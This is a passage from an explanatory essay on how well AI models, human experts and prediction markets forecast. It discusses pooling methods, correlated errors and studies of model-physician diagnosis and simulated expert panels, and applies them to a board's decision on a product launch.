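Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices. The prompts for market questions can include a recent price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus compared runs of ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without the price, using an index where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 71. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. The superforecasters also saw prices, so access to prices did not favor the models over them. But nobody is betting on the board's new product, so a model would have no market price to use.

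Results on dataset questions may be more relevant to the board, because a sales forecast can also start from a series of past figures. In preliminary results in July 2026, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. The institute suggests that models have an advantage because the work is mostly looking up data and calculating how often similar things have happened.

### Ten chosen bots against all 274

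Pooling more bots made the summer 2026 result much worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, equivalent to giving the correct outcome a probability of about 62% when the professionals gave it 70%. The best ten bots did slightly better in the third quarter of 2024, though on different questions.

The formula for correlated errors shows how this can happen. Suppose ten strong bots each have an error variance of 1, and their errors correlate at 0.6. Their average has an error variance of 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 0.64. Suppose 90 weak bots then join, each with an error variance of 4, and their errors correlate at 0.6 with one another and at 0.25 with those of the strong bots.

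| Pool | Share of weight on the weak bots | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strong bots | 0% | 0.64 |
| All 100, equal weights | 90% | 2.05 |
| All 100, best weights | 7% | 0.63 |

The weak bots' forecasts contain some information that the strong bots' forecasts lack, since the best pool gives them some weight. But a plain average gives them 90% of the weight because there are so many of them, and this more than triples the error variance. Leaving them out is almost as good as weighting them perfectly, and much easier. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions, which protects a pool from a few extreme forecasts but not from a majority of weak bots.

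Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. Picking them by the questions that both groups answered would favour bots that got lucky on those. A board choosing between models should likewise score them on one set of past launches and check the choice on another.

### Learning how much weight each model deserves

A forecaster can also keep every model and estimate a weight for each from past questions. Douven did this with 160 older questions and tested the results on the 94 whose answers no model could have seen in training. He used logistic regression, which gives each model a single weight, and a small neural network, which can combine the forecasts in more complicated ways. He also trained a second network on nearly all of the first 208 questions and searched for a simple formula to approximate it. The formula he found uses only the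 difference between two models' forecasts. Those 208 questions include 48 of the 94 test questions, so the formula's score may overstate its accuracy.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |
| Simple average of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Formula with two models | 0.243 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The learned weights clearly beat the simple average, but so does answering 50% every time. Much of the improvement may come from keeping forecasts near 50%, where penalties are never large. The two-model formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and computes 1/(1 + e^−*x*) from the difference *x*. If Gemini Pro gives 80% and Haiku gives 50%, the result is 57%.

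Caution can explain only part of the gain. When one event that happened and one that didn't were picked at random, the simple average gave the event that happened the higher probability in 50% of such pairs, no better than chance, while logistic regression did so in 63%. Moving every forecast towards 50% leaves their order unchanged, so weighting the models must have captured some real information from them.

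Douven thinks the weights exploit differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were, which falls just short of statistical significance with only 15 models, and hardly at all with its accuracy. Contamination may also have affected the weights, because some models had probably seen the answers to the questions used to fit them. Nine of the weights were negative, and a negative weight that resulted from contamination could make forecasts worse on new questions.

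Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether pooling the forecasts of two weaker models can match a stronger one. They used ForecastBench forecasts by 70 models, in 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions or parts of questions. In each group, they set aside the model with the best Brier score, paired up the others, learned two weights per pair from about half of the data, and tested the pairs on the other half.

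| Result on the test data | Learned weights | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs at least as good as the best model | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Pairs within 5% of the best model's score | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Pairs at least as good as both their members | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Groups with a pair at least as good as the best model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The learned weights do not have to add up to one, so they can also correct a tendency to forecast too high. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, forecasts of 80% and 60% become 58%, where a simple average would give 70%. Peng and colleagues found that correcting each model separately generally did not account for the gains, so combining different models also helped.

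Adding models beyond the second helped little. With three models, the pool matched the best model in 12 of the 16 groups, and with four or five the number fell back to 11. Each additional model also adds a weight to estimate, which is another source of error.

Peng and colleagues got the 11 of 16 in hindsight, by looking for the best pair in each group on the test data. With about 70 pairs per group to choose from, some would have done well by luck. The benchmark had the same advantage, because it was the model that did best on the test data. The 28.1% is a better guide to what a board could expect, and it means that a randomly chosen pair of weaker models failed to match the strongest model in more than two thirds of cases.

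The test may also have been too easy for the learned weights. In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues randomly assigned parts of questions to the two halves, so one half could contain "Will it rain in both cities?" and the other "Will it rain in the first city but not the second?" The weights could then benefit from outcomes closely related to those in the test.

The gains also depended on the subject. They were larger in finance, where the best models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247, than in politics, where the best scored between 0.075 and 0.111. Matching a finance score of 0.247 takes little skill, because answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

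Learning weights requires a long record. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 examples for two weights, and Douven had 160 for fifteen. A board with twenty past launches cannot reliably estimate fifteen weights, and even two would be doubtful. The board could instead drop the models that did badly on those launches and average the best two or three equally. If that average has been overconfident, the board could also move the new forecast partway towards the company's usual success rate.

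### Letting the models read each other's forecasts

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested groups of three language models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Each group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of them. The members first made independent forecasts, then each read all three forecasts with their reasoning and revised its own. The median of the revised forecasts served as the group's forecast. In half of the conditions all three members received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different part.

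Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
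| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Deliberation reduced the log loss of different models by about 4%, which is like assigning a probability of 61% instead of 60% to the event that happened. Copies of one model did not improve and may have become slightly worse, perhaps because each copy's reasoning contained few points that the others had missed. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not have been after a standard correction for running four tests.

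Using different models seems to have mattered at least as much as deliberation. Before any deliberation, the mixed groups' log loss was already 0.024 lower than the copies' when information was shared, and 0.042 lower when it was divided. Schneider and Schramm did not test this difference, but using different models needs no extra queries, while deliberation needs a second round.

The background information did not significantly improve the first forecasts, so the experiment cannot show how much models gain by sharing useful facts. Sharing might help more when a board's sales and finance departments have separate, relevant figures, though the board could also put all the figures in every prompt.

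### The parts of a decision that a tournament cannot score

Tournament questions have a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so somebody has already turned a vague concern into a precise question, which is often hard to do well. The board's question about 100,000 units in the first year would qualify, but its answer would take a year, whereas a Metaculus season takes four months. Good Judgment points out that such short-term questions limit what the tournaments can establish about longer forecasts. Many tournament questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. In Dominus's data, about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, whereas boards rarely meet to discuss outcomes that are nearly certain.

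Advice on whether to launch is harder to score than a forecast of whether sales will reach the target. If the board doesn't launch, nobody finds out whether the 55% forecast was any good. If it launches at a price of 40 euros, nobody observes what would have happened at 30. Tournaments also don't test whether a model would have suggested a third option, such as selling in one region first, or establish how much weight the company should give to the jobs its employees could lose if the launch fails.

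Some parts of the decision have outcomes that will be known soon enough to be useful. The board could ask its models whether the main retailer will renew its contract by March, whether the trial shop will sell 500 units in its first month, and whether the rival will announce a competing product by summer. It could record the forecasts, score them as the outcomes become known, and use the scores when it next chooses which models to consult.

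## Tests of what models add to human experts and markets

Forecasting tournaments mostly test whether models are more accurate than people, but a board with a sales department needs to know whether pooling the department's forecasts with a model's improves them. A test of this should compare the human pool alone with the human pool plus models and, ideally, with the human pool plus more humans. The third arm is useful because almost any extra forecaster with somewhat different errors improves a small panel, so beating the original panel doesn't show that a model adds more than another analyst would.

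Few researchers include the third arm. Among the studies below, only one, on medical diagnosis, tests whether a model adds more than another person.

### Weak models added to markets and crowds

Tiwari and colleagues, who used Brier scores to restate the condition under which a second source helps, also tested that condition on 4,974 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and existing forecasts. The forecasts came from two prediction markets (Polymarket, where people bet real money on events, and Manifold), forecasting crowds, and statistical models of figures such as economic indicators. Four open-weight models from OpenAI and Meta gave their own probabilities without seeing those forecasts or being able to search the web.

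Even the best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, 24.94% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. The researchers had first corrected the existing forecasts for any consistent over- or underconfidence, so that this correction would not count as a gain from adding the models. Combining all four models with the existing forecasts still improved the score by 3.35%, to 0.0732 (95% confidence interval 1.80 to 4.90%). This gain is about the same as removing an error of five percentage points from every forecast.

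The weights for each forecast came only from questions already settled by then. Each source of forecasts had its own weights, but those for a source with few settled questions were based largely on the weights that worked best overall. When all sources shared one set of weights, the improvement was only 1.9%.

| Existing forecast | Questions | Brier score alone | With the models | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
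| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Crowd forecasts from ForecastBench's data | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
| INFER, a forecasting platform | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| Statistical models of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |
| Four other statistical sources | 306 | 0.1779 | 0.1755 | 1.3% |

The gains on Polymarket and on each of the four sources in the last row were too small to distinguish from zero. The models clearly helped on the other sources.

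Models also added more where fewer people had taken part. Within each source, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the market and crowd questions by number of participants or amount of trading and divided them into quarters. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the least active quarter and 0.03 in the most active. At those weights, a 15-point disagreement between the models and a market would move the pooled forecast by 3 points in the least active quarter and by less than half a point in the most active. Prices in a busy market probably already reflect most of the information a model has. The researchers caution that participation is not a direct measure of accuracy and that the pattern is only observational.

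The models had no recent news, so it is a little surprising that they helped at all. They may have added information about how often similar events happen, which a small crowd focused on the latest headlines can neglect. Or they may have seen some of the answers, since all the questions were already settled when the models made their forecasts. The researchers left at least 31 days between the end of each model's training data and the date of the question, but they acknowledge that this cannot rule out leaks.

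A second test on 1,173 later questions produced a similar gain of 0.0023. The confidence interval, from −0.0004 to 0.0049, includes zero, so this test supports the main result but doesn't confirm it. Neither test shows whether a few more human forecasters would have helped a quiet market more than the models did.

### A stronger system beside heavily traded markets

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a forecasting system built by their employer, the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model search the news and forecast separately, another looks up the points on which they disagree, and a formula then moves the result away from 50%, because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

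The researchers made 1,610 forecasts, at five dates for each of 322 heavily traded markets on politics, the economy and technology. The market prices had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system scored 0.126. The combination of the two that best fitted the outcomes gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106, about 4% better than the prices alone.

With mean squared errors of 0.111 for the prices and 0.126 for the system, the formula for the best weight gives the system 0.33 if the average product of the two errors was about 0.096. This is below 0.111, so the system could help even though it was less accurate than the prices. The implied correlation between the errors is about 0.81, but the shared outcomes inflate this figure, as they did Spiro's 0.77.

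The five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so the evidence is weaker than 1,610 independent questions would provide. The researchers give no confidence interval for the gain itself. On an easier set of 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 against 0.097 for the prices, and adding the prices did not improve its score. In a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, it scored 0.100 against 0.111 for the prices, but 64 questions are too few to show which is more accurate. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In a busy market, a model probably needs current information to add anything to the price.

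No market exists for the board's new product, and its sales department is more like a small crowd than like Polymarket. That is encouraging, because the small crowds gained most from adding a model. But Tiwari and colleagues waited to combine forecasts until they had 150 settled questions to learn the weights from, and the board has perhaps twenty past launches. It would have to guess the model's weight, and 0.1 or 0.2 would do less damage than equal weights if the model turned out to be poor.

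### Why other studies found no benefit

In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found that combining people with models produced worse forecasts than the best model alone. They asked people and models which of 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a site where the public funds new products, would raise the most money. Both worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words while the fundraising was still going on. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects.

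| Ranking | Correlation with the actual ranking |
|---|---|
| 346 managers together | 0.19 |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

Every larger combination of people, models or both also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Only the pair of strong models did better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

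Somebody who starts with the investor's forecast would still gain from adding the model, which raised the correlation in the table from 0.45 to 0.67. That is a much larger gain than the models brought to any market. Csaszar and colleagues compared the combination with the best model, whereas Tiwari and colleagues compared theirs with the existing forecast. In both studies, the combination was better than the forecast the decision-maker would have had without models. In the venture tournament, however, using the model alone would have improved the forecast further.

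Equal weights account for part of the loss. If two rankings have correlations *a* and *b* with the outcome and *c* with each other, then the correlation of their average with the outcome is approximately

(*a* + *b*) / √(2(1 + *c*))

With *a* = 0.74 and *b* = 0.45, the formula gives the observed 0.67 if *c* is 0.58, the highest correlation that Csaszar and colleagues report between an investor and a leading model. Better weights would have avoided the loss but brought no real gain, because this investor mostly repeated the model's judgment with extra errors. The investor should get a positive weight only if *b* is greater than *a* × *c*, which is 0.43, and 0.45 is barely above that. If an equally accurate investor's ranking had correlated with the model's at only 0.2, even the plain average would have reached 0.77.

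The tournament also gave people little chance to contribute, because they saw only the same summaries as the models. A sales department would also know its customers and its past launches. The managers made roughly one judgment for each comparison, so their joint ranking involved less averaging than one might assume from the figure of 346. Nobody could have known beforehand which of the 20 models would win. The models' accuracy rankings in a second sample of 26 projects correlated at only about 0.54 with their rankings in the first, so a board that has to choose a model in advance would probably do worse than the 0.74.

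Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench seems to contradict the market results more directly. After a correction for 527 simultaneous tests, no entry was reliably more accurate than the market price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction.

This test was somewhat harder than it sounds because entrants saw a price that was ten days old, but their forecasts were compared with the price on the day they were due. Where both prices are known, the newer one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored higher than repeating the older price would have, though Dominus did not test whether those differences were due to chance.

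Dominus tested whether entries could replace the market and did not test combining them with it. Bridgewater's system would have failed that test because it was 14% worse than the market prices, yet combining the two gave better forecasts than the prices alone. The entrants that saw a price mostly used it poorly, as did the models in the 2024 study that did worse than a simple average of their forecasts and the human median. It is safer to get a separate forecast from the model and combine it with the price or median using a formula.

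### Physicians and models on the same cases

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared adding models to a group of physicians with adding more physicians. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals, along with 40,762 sets of diagnoses that qualified physicians had made for those cases. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for every case. To pool the lists, the researchers scored the diagnosis ranked *r* as 1/*r*, multiplied by a weight for its source. They set the weights using one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

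Adding the best model, the second-best model or all five models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. For the third- and fourth-best models, the result depended on the size of the group and the measure of accuracy. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, usually helped a little compared with adding nobody. For the single most likely diagnosis, adding all five models was not consistently better than adding only the best one.

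The benefit comes from the limited overlap between the models' errors and the physicians'. The most complete of the five models left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and individual physicians left it off in 49%. Physicians supplied the diagnosis in 30% of the cases that this model missed, so both missed it in about 24% of all cases. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed it in 0.34 × 0.49, or 17%. These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.3. That is low enough for a model to help a small panel, though in the earlier example a human-model correlation of 0.3 was too high to help ten people whose errors correlated at 0.2.

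The set-up favoured the models because they always listed five diagnoses, whereas a physician could enter as few as one. Some of the physicians' misses may therefore only reflect shorter lists. The physicians also worked from the same text as the models and could not examine patients, as they can in practice. The models date from 2023 and 2024. A more accurate model today would deserve more weight and might leave the physicians less to correct.

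*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models. Eight physicians, four leading models and Doctorina, a medical AI product, conducted 150 simulated consultations in Polish and had to ask for the information they needed. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the intended one in 82% of cases, compared with 67 to 79% for the four models and 57% for the physicians. Several of the researchers work for Doctorina's developer, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

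The shared failures are more relevant to the value of a mixed panel. All five AI systems missed the intended diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case missed it too. If the physicians' misses had been unrelated to the models', there would have been at most three or four such cases, or about 43% of the eight. Some cases were evidently hard for everyone, and others may have had debatable answers because the researchers invented the cases and chose the correct diagnoses.

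As with pools of models, nobody can select an answer that no panel member has given. In 8 of 150 cases (5.3%), all five AI systems missed the answer. Including the physicians would have reduced this only to 7 cases (4.7%).

In 72 of the 150 cases, some AI systems had the right diagnosis and others did not. A physician's opinion might still have helped to choose between them, but Nkansah and colleagues did not test that. Each case also had only one or two physicians, so the study cannot show what a larger human panel would have caught.

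### How to measure the overlap

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) that hospitals should measure this overlap on their own cases before they adopt a model. They propose an audit but have not yet carried one out. Clinicians would first record their diagnoses without seeing the model's answer. The model would then work on the same information, and assessors would sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. Accuracy alone would not distinguish between two models that are each right 90% of the time, even if one fails on the cases that clinicians also get wrong and the other catches their mistakes.

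In an invented example with 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The 1.5% in the example is 2.1 times as high. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could refuse a model if this ratio exceeds, for example, 1.2.

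That limit seems too strict. In the example, the model is right in 84% of the cases that the clinician gets wrong. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.1, but the ratio can still be high when both kinds of error are rare. In the data of Zöller and colleagues, the ratio for the most complete model and an individual physician is about 1.4, which would also fail the test, yet adding models improved the physicians' diagnoses. Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a pair with unrelated errors would pass an audit of 1,000 cases only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time.

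A better standard would be the overlap between two clinicians' errors on the same cases. If they share more errors than the clinician and the model do, and the model is about as accurate as they are, then the model is the better second opinion. The four counts are still worth collecting, and a board could do the same for its past launches by recording whether only the sales department, only the model, both or neither predicted each result correctly. With twenty launches it would learn little about the correlation, but it might notice that both were wrong about every launch in a new country.

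In the hospital example, only the model is right in 8% of cases and only the clinician is right in 6%, so someone still has to decide which answer to believe in that 14%. Amoei and colleagues would send these cases to a second clinician who has seen neither answer.

### What happens when one source sees the other's answer

Sources that make different errors when working separately may make the same ones once they see each other's answers. Tiwari and colleagues measured this by asking their models the same 4,974 questions again, this time with the existing forecast in the prompt.

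| | Model answers separately | Model sees the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average distance from the existing forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain from the best combination | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

Seeing the forecast made the models more accurate but reduced what they added by 53%. A board that judged the two versions by accuracy alone would choose the one that adds less. If the board includes the sales department's forecast in the prompt and the model returns a similar figure, that figure does not independently confirm the forecast.

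*From Tool to Teammate* reports a similar result with physicians, from a randomised trial of a version of ChatGPT adapted for working with clinicians. Some clinicians saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. According to Amoei and colleagues, a later analysis of 58 cases showed that the model listed every one of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. The model may have listed other diagnoses too, so its second opinions were not necessarily worthless, but its agreement gave clinicians little reason to be more confident.

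The order made no significant difference to the clinicians' final scores (*p* = 0.22). Those who got the model's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who got it second scored 6.8 points higher. Both groups benefited, so consulting a model can still help when clinicians' judgments are less independent of it. However, the scores measure how well clinicians reasoned with help, not how often the model would have caught a serious mistake.

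People can also defer to the model. Amoei and colleagues cite another randomised trial, in which incorrect recommendations from a language model reduced physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. The simplest protection is for people and the model to each give an answer before seeing the other's. The sales department can write down its forecast before anyone opens the chatbot, and whoever questions the model can leave the department's figure out of the prompt. The board can then show each side the other's reasons, but still average the original forecasts.

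### Panels of simulated experts

Some researchers want models to replace the panel of human experts. Organisations often use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly. Experts give separate estimates with their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the procedure with language models in every role. Each panel had five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all running on the same model.

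They first asked how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of increasing ability. Two human panels had already answered. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's panel must have differed from the second by at least 11.6 points on average. Its close match with the first is therefore weak evidence that it was right.

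The match was weaker for sea-level rise from the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, which 22 experts had estimated. For 2050 under strong warming, the experts' median was 120 millimetres, while both models' medians were about 65. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations from after 2018 to the instructions, GPT-5.1's medians fell by another 11 to 28%. Rerunning a model with new evidence is much easier than reconvening 22 experts, but nobody can yet check whether the new figures are better.

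A panel of model personas that exactly reproduced the median answer of a human panel would add no information to that median. A company that can't afford experts could use the personas instead, but only questions with known answers can show whether models improve on a human panel.

Agreement between models and experts also has several possible causes. The models may have reasoned well from the same evidence, or learned to write what experts usually write. Copying is unlikely here, because the human studies of cyber risk came out after the models' training data ended, and the models did not reproduce the figures from the ice-sheet study, which they might have read. A shared starting point is a more plausible cause. In the malware study, people and models were both told that the attacker had a 25% chance of success without AI. For the easiest task, all the panels then gave figures between 27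 and 34%. The panels generally agreed most closely near such starting points and diverged when they had to extrapolate.

Lorenz and Fritz did test the models on some questions with known answers. The panels predicted how well an AI agent would do on a set of computer-security tasks, given other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always predicting the other agents' average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, the predictions were little better than noise, so the models had evidently drawn on useful information about the products. But no human panel made the same predictions, so we can't tell from this test what the models would have added to one.

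The personas contributed little variety. In a study of ransomware, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary circulated, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only shrank to 4.4. Replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average malware estimates by 3 points or less. Similarly, in the euro-area study, thousands of biographies produced nearly the same forecast. Five personas that agree to within half a point are closer to one opinion than to five, and Lorenz and Fritz warn that the final spread is a poor measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

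In the ransomware study, models from two developers also shared an error. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount per payment, but four of the five personas on each model started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. More personas would not have exposed the misreading. The researchers found it because they had human estimates to compare with and looked into the gap.

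Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report similar doubts from a workshop of 22 specialists. Participants wanted simulated experts to work, since few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and those who do are expensive. But the simulated experts' estimates lack a check against real outcomes, and human groups disagree so much that they are an uncertain benchmark. It is also circular for a model to estimate the dangers of systems like itself. A company would face a milder version of this problem if it asked a chatbot whether to buy more services from the chatbot's developer.

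Jackson and colleagues favour combining automated estimates with human oversight. A company that can afford only two or three experts could have them answer a sample of the questions before seeing the simulated panel's estimates. It could then investigate the largest gaps between the two sets of answers, first checking whether they came from different interpretations of the question.
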